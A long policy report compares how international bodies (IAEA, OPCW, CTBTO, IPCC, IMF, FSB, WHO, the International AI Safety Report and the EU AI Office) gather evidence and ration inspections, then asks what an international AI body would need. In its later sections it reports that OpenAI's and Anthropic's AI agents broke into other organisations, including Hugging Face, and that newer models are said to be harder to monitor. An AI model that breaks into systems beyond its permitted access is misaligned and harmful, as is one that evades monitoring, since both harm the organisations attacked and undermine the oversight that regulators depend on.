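As the IAEA describes the method, a group of specialists lists the ways a state could obtain material for a weapon, such as taking fuel from a declared reactor or enriching uranium at a secret plant. The group estimates how long each path would take and classes it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five) or long term (five or more). Short paths, and those that involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium, get higher detection targets. The group then chooses which checks to make and how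 often, and looks for single visits that can serve several targets.

A country with an enrichment plant might be able to produce weapon material within a year, while a country with a small research reactor might need eight years to build everything else in secret. Inspectors might visit the enrichment plant every month and the reactor once a year. For the second country, analysts in Vienna would spend more of their effort looking for purchases of enrichment equipment.

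Some governments distrusted this approach when the secretariat presented it in 2013. Russia, for example, worried that the agency would make political judgements about countries or rely on intelligence from their rivals. The IAEA (2014) answered members' questions in a long supplement. The agency maintains that it uses technical criteria, applies them uniformly and gains no new legal rights. It has since standardised the method further, which makes favouritism harder. By mid-2025 it had applied the refined version to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It had not yet adapted the method to more difficult cases.

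The new plans have barely changed the total number of inspections. The agency says this is consistent with the need to stay "within existing resource requirements", a phrase similar to the one in the UN panel's resolution. The old total may have been about right, or officials may have set detection targets that the existing staff could meet. The second explanation seems at least partly true, because the officials' instructions take account of what each measure costs. There is nothing wrong with choosing affordable targets, but the agency doesn't publish its targets for individual states, so outsiders can't tell how much risk it has accepted to stay within its budget.

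### A flat budget and more to inspect

In 2023 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or roughly five days per activity. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 activities at more than 1,400 locations, according to the news site El Balad. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that the average number of activities per location fell slightly, to a little over two a year.

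The agency also drew conclusions for fewer states, 179 in 2025 compared with 189 in 2023. The drop was due to an old protocol rather than a lack of money. Eleven states with little nuclear activity still have this protocol, which suspends most of their reporting and inspection duties, and the agency has stopped drawing conclusions for such states. More inspectors wouldn't help unless those governments accepted the newer version.

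The IAEA secretariat proposed a 2026 budget that would rise with prices, but governments kept it at the 2025 level in euros. The IAEA had estimated that its costs would rise by 3.8 per cent a year. On that estimate, the €171.4 million for nuclear verification will fall short of a budget that kept up with prices by about €6.5 million in 2026 and about €13 million in 2027.

The agency has an order of priority for what remains. It must first do the work that its legal agreements and governing bodies require, which it may not postpone. Projects that make inspections more effective come second, and optional work that states request comes third. This order protects this year's inspections but leaves much of the equipment for future ones to donors. The agency wants to spend €12.1 million on capital projects for verification in 2026, but the regular budget covers only €1.0 million of that. Another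 €40.2 million in running costs for verification has no regular funding.

The IAEA has automated some of its inspection work. It uses image-recognition software to review camera footage from seven facilities in Canada, which saves inspectors a good deal of time. Inspectors can check newer seals on the spot instead of at headquarters, and sensors send data from reactors to Vienna. But these savings require upfront investment, which the flat budget restricts more than other spending.

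Governments know the arrangement can't last indefinitely. The European Union warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (May 2026) that repeated budgets of this kind "entail real cuts" and that safeguards would probably need more money. It then supported the next such budget "in the spirit of consensus". Late payment adds to the problem. Unpaid contributions stood at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*.

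### Open sources and satellite images

Since Iraq, the IAEA has built the kind of permanent analysis staff that governments refused to give UN headquarters. Separate groups of analysts process states' declarations, evaluate measurements and samples, study satellite images, and search open sources, including commercial databases. The agency also uses trade information, which can reveal that a country is buying parts for a type of plant it has not declared. Software collects and sorts much of the open material, and analysts check what it selects.

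The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It can order them directly from companies' catalogues, including radar images, which can be taken through cloud and at night. The agency can compare these images with any a government offers, whereas UN officials in the 1990s had to take American satellite images largely on trust.

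Declarations make images much more useful. If an image shows new cooling equipment at a site that a state has declared as a warehouse, an analyst can check the state's earlier reports, search for purchases of pumps, and suggest that inspectors ask for access. Without a declaration, the analyst would see an unusual building but have no official account to check it against.

The IAEA also has to reach conclusions every year, so its analysts have a deadline and a regular user for their work. Governments would find it hard to abolish them without damaging safeguards as a whole. By contrast, no UN department would have had to use reports from EISAS, the larger analysis unit that governments refused in the early 2000s. One unusually demanding IAEA performance measure is that no information should later emerge that casts doubt on a conclusion. The agency's work in Iraq before 1991 would have failed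 this measure badly.

Even so, satellite images can't replace access, because they can show a damaged building but not how much uranium is inside. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium. In January, seven months later, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the material. The agency's goal for such material is one month. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

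### How the OPCW rations inspections

The OPCW has a similar system, but governments control the number of inspections more directly. In the OPCW's two-year budget, its members approved 210 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so the 2026 programme will reach about 4 per cent of them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also limits how many inspections of lower-risk plants a country can receive each year. The maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the number of such plants, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 of these plants would have at most eight inspections, and a country with 1,000 would have at most 20, so each plant in the larger industry is much less likely to be inspected. The limit keeps costs predictable and reassures companies, but it doesn't match inspections to risk as closely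 as the IAEA's method is meant to.

As a stronger measure, the convention lets a state that suspects another of cheating request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, at as little as 12 hours' notice (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A challenge is a public accusation, and one that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

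### Naming the attackers in Syria

The OPCW's inspectors could originally investigate whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, but their mandate did not include identifying who. In 2015 a Security Council resolution gave that task to a joint UN-OPCW team. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal.

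Britain and other governments then took the question to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds of those voting, to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The secretariat set up a small Investigation and Identification Team, which took cases where inspectors had concluded that an attack probably happened but nobody had assigned blame.

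Russia argued that the members had gone beyond what the convention allows. It said the convention had created a technical body, that assigning blame was up to the Security Council, and that a new function required a formal amendment. Any member can defeat an amendment by voting against it, so requiring one would have restored Russia's veto. The decision's supporters replied that the convention lets members act on any question within its scope to promote its aims, and that identifying an attacker is a finding of fact and does not convict anyone.

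The supporters' argument is stronger, but not overwhelmingly so. Under the convention, inspectors investigating an attack already had to report any information that might show where the weapons came from. But that provision covers evidence they happen to collect, and a standing team to find culprits extends it considerably.

In November 2019, members approved a 2020 budget that included money for the team, by 106 votes to 19 and over Russian objections. Governments gave further money voluntarily. Because members could settle budgets by vote, a few opponents could not stop the work as they had stopped EISAS in a committee that needed consensus. Members voted again in 2021, passing the organisation's first two-year budget by 102 votes to 12, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

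Most of the OPCW's work in Syria still depends on donors. That work has grown because the government that took over after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 has been helping inspectors look for remaining weapons. In 2025 the OPCW's members decided to fund the Syria mission mainly through voluntary contributions, and added €438,498 from an old budget surplus. They also encouraged moving all core programmes gradually into the regular budget. Early in 2026 Switzerland gave €200,000 for work in Syria, and Greece gave €100,000. According to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, the team published its fifth report that January. The team has therefore lasted, but it relies on money that governments can withdraw more quietly than they could cancel its mandate.

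### A broad ban with four staff

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can consult that state or complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about companies' proprietary information. American officials also doubted that inspections would catch cheats, since a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in ordinary equipment and destroy it before inspectors arrive. The IAEA's methods would not solve this problem.

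In 2006 members of the Biological Weapons Convention created the Implementation Support Unit, with three staff in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. They agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The staff organise meetings, help governments find contacts and assistance, and collect annual reports in which states describe their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Many states don't send a report, and the unit can't demand one. Its mandate also doesn't let it judge whether the reports it receives are true.

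More staff would help the unit translate reports and chase missing ones, but would not make it an analysis unit, because the members have not asked it to assess compliance or given it a way to check. The unit is limited more by its mandate than by its budget, so a larger budget without a new mandate would mostly pay for better meetings.

### Strong monitoring before the treaty takes effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

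The countries that signed the treaty set up a Preparatory Commission to build the monitoring system before the treaty takes effect. The commission has been preparing for 30 years. More than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are running, including some in the United States and China, which never ratified the treaty, and in Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases.

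The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software produces a first list of events within hours, and analysts then remove false alarms and improve the estimated locations. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

The centre gives its data and analysis to member governments, which judge for themselves whether an explosion was a nuclear test. This probably helps the centre survive politically, because no government has to fear its verdict. Governments with good scientists can also check the centre's work against the raw readings, and those without them get data they could never afford to collect. The system is weaker at resolving doubtful cases, because only an inspection can settle some of them, and the organisation may not carry one out until the treaty takes effect. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of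 its executive council would have to approve.

The nuclear test-ban monitoring network shows that governments can fund serious analysis before they agree to be bound by a treaty. This was possible partly because a nuclear explosion produces signals that cross borders, so monitors need little help from the country responsible. Biological weapons work seldom produces such signals, and the people who oversee it have neither sensors nor a right to enter laboratories.

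### What carries over to AI

People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have inspections in mind. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that some proposals would monitor advanced AI chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. The comparison fits chips much better than it fits the models that run on them.

Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that if somebody takes a kilogram of plutonium from a plant, the plant has a kilogram less. A trained AI model is a file, so somebody can copy it while the original stays in place, and no balance would show a loss. The IAEA also knows roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount has not changed much since the 1940s. Nobody can name an equivalent amount of AI capability. A model may fail a test of hacking skill in March and pass it in June, with no new training, because someone has given it better tools or more time to work.

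Inspectors could track advanced chips much as they track uranium. Only a few companies make the chips, each one is a physical object, and the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them in buildings that use enormous amounts of power. A state could declare its chips, and inspectors could keep a balance of opening stock, purchases, sales and scrapped units. If a state declared 100,000 chips and inspectors could account for only 96,000, they could ask about the other 4,000. Analysts could also compare the declaration with sales records and satellite images, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

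But the balance would show where the chips are but not what they are doing. A data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one recommending films. Chips also aren't used up, so inspectors would need to measure their use over time. For example, 50,000 chips running for 100 days do the same amount of work as 25,000 running for 200. This would require trustworthy logs or monitoring devices inside the data centre, which companies may resist for the reason the United States gave in 2001. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a threshold based on chips would miss more each year unless someone kept lowering it. A thief with a copy of a finished model might need only a few chips to run it.

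The IAEA's way of rationing inspections could be more useful to an AI body than its way of counting. The AI body could list the paths by which a company or state might reach a dangerous capability, estimate how long each would take, and give the shortest ones the most attention. It would need different time bands, though, because the IAEA's "near term" covers anything up to two years, which would put most of frontier AI in a single category.

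The hardest part of the comparison is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts its inspections mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, and its five nuclear-armed members can choose what to show. If governments copied this for AI, inspectors would have their weakest powers in the United States and China, where they would most need them. Wasil also points out that enforcement has depended on the major powers, as when Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council. The IAEA's founders at least started with a widely shared understanding of what an atomic bomb could do. Governments do not yet agree as widely on which AI capabilities are dangerous, and inspectors would need that agreement to decide what to look for.

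## How do climate, finance and health bodies produce their analysis?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors gather much of their own evidence on site, but most other international bodies that study a problem use different methods. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on unpaid scientists who review published research. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) employs its own economists and sends them to question governments. The Financial Stability Board borrows staff and data from national regulators. World Health Organization (WHO) analysts in Berlin search public sources for signs of new outbreaks. The International AI Safety Report works much like the IPCC, but on a yearly cycle.

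The IMF figures and the sizes of the secretariats are approximate.

| Body | Who does the work | Money | Main output | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 664 unpaid authors; fewer than 20 secretariat staff | $9 million a year, voluntary | Assessments of climate research | Five to seven years |
| IMF | 3,000 permanent staff | $1.5 billion a year, mostly its own income | Country reviews and world forecasts | Yearly reviews, twice-yearly forecasts |
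| Financial Stability Board | A few dozen staff, many on loan, plus national regulators | Mostly from the Bank for International Settlements | Reports on weak points in finance | Months to a year |
| WHO hub in Berlin | WHO staff and outside partners | €15 million from Germany in 2026, plus other donors | Detection of possible outbreaks | Hours to days |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 outside experts; a secretariat in Britain | UK government | Review of research on general-purpose AI | A year, with shorter updates |

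### Unpaid authors and a negotiated summary

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. The panel does no research of its own and does not monitor the climate, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) explains. Its secretariat in Geneva organises meetings and travel, while small technical units support the authors.

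The IPCC can afford its assessments because its authors work for free. The current cycle has 664 of them, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. If each gave 300 hours, they would contribute about 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 110 full-time employees. The panel's own budget is only about $9 million a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*.

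Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report, then comment on drafts that outside experts also review. They later accept the long chapters as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced. This step "does not involve line-by-line discussion" (IPCC, 2024). Governments discuss only the summary for policymakers line by line, and this short document is the one ministers and journalists are most likely to read.

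De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how the approval sessions work, based partly on direct observation. Delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence while the authors sit on a podium and answer objections. If a few delegates still object to a sentence, they meet the authors informally in a corner or corridor. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a formal group led by one developed and one developing country. The sentence passes once nobody objects. If the delegates can't agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

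Governments that have approved the IPCC's findings find it awkward to dispute them later, for example in climate negotiations. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that the IPCC's findings helped persuade governments to include the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, and that international courts have cited its reports. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some usefully check abstract statements against reality.

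Approving an IPCC summary doesn't commit a government to much. After approving the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at that year's climate summit.

Governments also use the sessions to remove or soften findings they dislike. In 2014 they fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, because it was relevant to the coming Paris negotiations, and the summary left the graph out. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes major emitters, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakening the summary approved in 2023. Governments also influence the text before the sessions, when authors avoid wording they expect a government to reject.

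Governments can't easily change a statement without the authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism. De Pryck recounts that when delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative. Anyone who wants the full evidence can also still read the chapters, though few ministers will.

An approval session usually lasts about a week, in a cycle of five to seven years. Drafting and review take up most of the cycle, and Tony Oweke argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that this time allows the reports to stand up to scientific scrutiny. Governments have recently caused a much longer delay than the approval session by using their control over the calendar.

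In October 2026, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish its next three main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). European countries and small island states, among others, want all three in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, argues that a fast process would exclude scientists from poorer countries. She has a point, because unpaid work on the reports is hardest for scientists whose employers can't spare them.

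*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion. The earliest would finish in September 2028 and the latest ten months later, in July 2029. Governments have argued over the timetable for nearly three years. They began another attempt to reach agreement, held online, on 1 December (New Vision, *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports*, 2026). The UN's AI panel is less exposed to this kind of dispute because the General Assembly set its schedule at one report a year.

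The dispute has also delayed funding, since the budget depends on the timetable. The panel's trust fund had already shrunk by about 30 per cent in recent years, partly because the United States stopped paying. A senior official warned that by the mid-year climate talks in Bonn, the panel had received only 19 per cent of its approved 2026 budget, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The panel's authors may work for free, but they need travel money and support staff to meet.

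### The IMF's economists

The IMF has advantages that the climate panel lacks. It pays its staff mainly from lending charges and investment income, so a government can't cut off its funding by withholding a yearly contribution. Its founding treaty also requires its 191 members to give it the information it needs to monitor their economic policies, and to consult with it when asked.

The IMF usually consults each member country once a year. A team of economists studies the country's figures, then visits to question the finance ministry, the central bank and often businesses and unions. The team writes a report for the IMF's Executive Board, whose members represent governments, and most countries agree to its publication. Staff in Washington also combine the country work into forecasts for the world economy.

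The IMF still missed the 2008 financial crisis. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, IMF economists broadly endorsed American financial policy, and even after house prices began to fall they did not expect the trouble to spread through the financial system. In the summer of 2008, weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, IMF managers thought the United States had avoided a hard landing.

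The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of IMF management, examined the IMF's monitoring from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). Its main explanation for missing the crisis was "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major crisis, according to a press account reposted in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011). IMF economists mostly shared the training and assumptions of the officials they were supposed to question, and they relied on economic models in which banks played little part.

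The evaluators also found that departments did not combine what they knew and that staff had little incentive to challenge the prevailing view. Some felt there were limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned publicly in 2005 that new financial products could make a disaster more likely. His warning had little effect on the IMF's official assessments, and the organisation had no reliable way to make his colleagues deal with the danger.

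The IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, accepted that it had failed to warn early or pointedly enough, calling this a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem*. The IMF's culture may have been slow to change. Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) reported that a second evaluation that year found that academics and national officials thought IMF research tended to reach predetermined conclusions.

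This is strong evidence that money and access are not enough, but the IMF's access had an important gap because its detailed reviews of countries' financial systems were voluntary, and the United States had not agreed to one before the crisis. The economists might have been more worried if they had spent months studying American banks' accounts. In their response to the evaluation, IMF staff noted that such reviews were becoming mandatory for the most important financial centres (IMF, 2011). Many economists outside the IMF also missed the crisis, so some of the blame belongs to the profession rather than to the way governments set up the IMF.

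### Pooling what national regulators know

G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, after the financial crisis showed that national regulators had watched their own banks but missed how risks connected across borders. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, and international bodies such as the IMF. Its charter creates no legal obligations. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based bank for central banks, hosts the secretariat and pays most of its costs.

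The Financial Stability Board's secretariat is small because members do much of the analysis. Central bankers and regulators sit on a committee that looks for weak points in the financial system, and each brings data and staff from their own institutions. Every November the board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. The board also reports yearly on lending and investment outside ordinary banks.

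This arrangement lets a few dozen people draw on the work of thousands of national experts. It also lets countries share confidential data on terms they can accept. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators set up a data hub at the Bank for International Settlements, to which national authorities send figures on the largest banks' dealings with one another. Strict rules govern who may see the results. The authorities would probably have refused to send such figures to a body with membership as open as the UN's.

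Pooling doesn't help if no member has the information. In March 2021 the American investment firm Archegos collapsed, and the banks that had financed its trades together lost more than $10 billion. Each bank knew about its own dealings with Archegos, but nobody knew the total across all the banks, because American rules exempted family investment firms from most reporting. The Financial Stability Board could not have obtained that total from its members before the collapse.

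The Financial Stability Board's published figures are often about a year old because regulators first have to collect them and make them comparable. The board can work faster on a single event. It published its review of the March 2020 market panic that November, which was quick for a report that so many authorities had to agree on, but too late to help anyone during the panic.

Twice a year, the board and the IMF also jointly warn finance ministers and central bank governors, in private, about unlikely but very damaging events. This exercise began after the 2008 crisis. Privacy makes it easier to name a country or a market without starting a panic, but outsiders can't check whether the warnings were any good.

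### Acting on rumours of disease

WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks, but governments sometimes hide them, as China did at first with the respiratory disease SARS in 2003. In 2005 WHO's members revised the legally binding International Health Regulations to let WHO act on unofficial reports.

If a local newspaper describes several unexplained cases of pneumonia, WHO analysts can assess the story and ask the government to verify it. The government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. WHO then offers help. If the government refuses and the danger is serious enough, WHO may tell other countries what it knows. Its Director-General can also declare an international emergency after hearing from an expert committee, even if the affected country objects.

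WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. On 31 December 2019 its staff picked up public reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. They asked China for information the next day, and China supplied some on 3 January.

WHO and the German government founded the Berlin hub in 2021 to improve the search for such signals. The hub runs a system that scans news, social media and radio broadcasts, and more than 150 countries use it. WHO as a whole holds the legal right to question governments and would keep it if the hub closed, but it can only ask about outbreaks it has noticed.

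Germany halved its contribution to the pandemic hub in 2026, from €30 million to €15 million, and committed the money for only one year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Germany to Halve Funding for Pandemic Hub Amid Global Health Pull-back*. Chikwe Ihekweazu, who runs WHO's emergencies programme, said he did not expect to cut posts in the short term, but that the scanning system could operate only at a "minimal viable level" that year. The hub also cut back joint projects with two leading German medical institutions and reduced fellowships for researchers from poorer countries. A separate hub project in Africa was not cut because Canada and Britain pay for it. Germany's draft budget for 2027 keeps the contribution at €15 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *Germany Plans More Cuts to Global Health Funding*.

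The hub is losing funding while taking on more work. Swissinfo reported that WHO cut its planned 2026–2027 budget by about 20 per cent after the United States, its largest donor, moved to leave. WHO is moving laboratory surveillance to Berlin to cut costs at its Geneva headquarters, according to GHTC's *WHO in transition*. Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts* found that the fund WHO uses to respond in the first days of an outbreak had fallen below $20 million, against a target of $100 million. WHO might detect an outbreak in time but struggle to pay for the response.

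### The International AI Safety Report

Britain, 27 other countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and agreed to a report on the state of the science of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat. The report reviews published research on what general-purpose models can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks.

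Governments have much less control over this report than over the climate panel's summary. Around 30 countries, the European Union and the UN nominate members of an advisory panel. These members comment on drafts and can record dissent, as Ireland's representative did in 2024, objecting that the interim report's tone was too negative. But the chair has the final say, so no government can remove material from the report.

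The writers can therefore work quickly. They published an interim report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. A year was too long to wait between editions, so they also issued two short updates in late 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards and risk management. Even so, the 2026 edition could not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened five months later.

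This speed comes with weaker political backing. No government has approved the findings, so nobody expects governments to treat them as settled in a negotiation. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The report also has no treaty or assessed budget to support it, so it depends heavily on Britain's continued interest.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, and proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, ideally hosted permanently by the network of national AI institutes, the OECD or the International Science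 Council.

The UN instead created a panel of independent experts whose yearly reports do not need government approval. This is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against, because they feared that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

As a result, the two reports overlap more than necessary. Both are yearly reviews of existing research, and Bengio helps to lead both. The UN panel covers more subjects, but on frontier AI the two groups mostly read the same studies. A warning that appears in both reports should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

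Some duplication is still useful. If Britain lost interest or the General Assembly let the UN panel lapse, the other report would continue. But the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, supports neither report, so the second does little to fill the most important gap in the first.

### Reviewing, collecting, forecasting and warning

The climate panel is the best of these bodies at reviewing research that governments will later have to act on together. Its method suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. A six-year review of frontier AI would describe models no longer in use. The International AI Safety Report reviews research well at the speed the subject requires, though governments can ignore it more easily than the climate panel's reports.

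The IMF is strongest at collecting information, because it can question almost every government and has the staff to understand the answers. The Financial Stability Board can get more sensitive data on individual banks, but only from a smaller group of countries and only if their regulators already collect it. WHO's hub collects faint early signals rather than detailed facts. The climate panel and the AI report collect only what researchers have already made available.

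All of these bodies find it hard to predict the future. The IMF is the most accountable forecaster of the group because it publishes numerical forecasts on a fixed schedule, so anyone can check its record. Its forecasts are useful in ordinary years but failed badly when the economy departed from past patterns. The Financial Stability Board is better at identifying what could fail than at predicting when. The climate panel mostly reports what would happen under different levels of emissions, without predicting which level governments will choose. The AI report can describe experts' forecasts and their disagreements, but it has no long record of its own.

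WHO is best equipped to give warning, because its rules specify whom it must ask, how soon they must answer and when it may tell everyone else. The IMF and the Financial Stability Board can alert ministers in private, but they hold their regular exercise only twice a year. Even WHO can't make governments respond. It declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and many governments did little until March.

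## What would an international body need in order to analyse frontier AI?

Bank regulators can order banks to hand over their data, but frontier AI developers keep much of the important evidence to themselves. An international body would therefore need access to unreleased models and company records to do its own analysis. It would also need to hear about incidents, hire people who understand the technology, pay for computing, protect confidential information and finish its work within weeks.

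The European Union's AI Office is the closest to such a body because it is the only supranational organisation with legal powers over frontier developers. Most of those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so its record is short.

### What the AI Office has to do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The Act's strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has singled out four dangers, listed in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model,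 cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. During an investigation it can interview the company's staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

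The office has many other jobs, such as supporting AI research and helping national authorities apply the rest of the Act. Only one of its six units, the AI Safety unit, concentrates on frontier models, so the office's total staff is a poor guide to how many models it can examine.

### Access to models and records

Until August the AI Office depended on companies to give access to their models voluntarily. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that from August companies would have to grant access where necessary.

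The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then. Virkkunen said that questions about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, and questions about copyright went to about 20 companies (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release.

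Mondaq describes the Commission's requests for information as legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the part of the Act that covers certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Under a separate article on general-purpose models, a developer also risks a fine for refusing to supply information. The Commission was still asking questions in late November, so nobody had yet tested how much a developer could withhold.

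OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their AI agents hacked into other organisations in the summer. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on reporting by Euronews.

Even a complete answer is still the company's own account. Suppose a developer writes that its model failed 95 of 100 hacking tests. With the company's records, an analyst could see whether the engineers had given the model good tools and enough time. With access to the model, the analyst could repeat the tests under better conditions and might find that it failed only 60. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament said that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.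 They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results.

### Reports of incidents

Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Act's reporting duty may have encouraged the companies to come forward, even though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

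But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and it is the first to judge whether an incident is serious. In November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

An international body would need evidence from sources besides the developers. Whistleblowers are one such source, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for them. Organisations that AI agents have attacked can also supply evidence, and they usually have less reason than the developer to play down an incident.

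### Staff and pay

When the European Commission was planning its AI Office in early 2024, it told member states that the office would need about 100 staff but that the EU's 2021–2027 budget had no extra money for it. Euronews (2024) reported that Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute funds. This resembles the UN's practice of assigning work "within existing resources", although the Commission did say how many people the work required.

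The office grew slowly. European Business Review counted about 85 staff in early 2025, with only about 30 assigned to the AI Act. By June 2026, Virkkunen put the total at more than 140, with more than 40 in the AI Safety unit. Other mid-2026 counts of that unit are slightly lower. For example, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. AP reported that the Commission was adding 38 people, but 38 was probably the unit's existing size.

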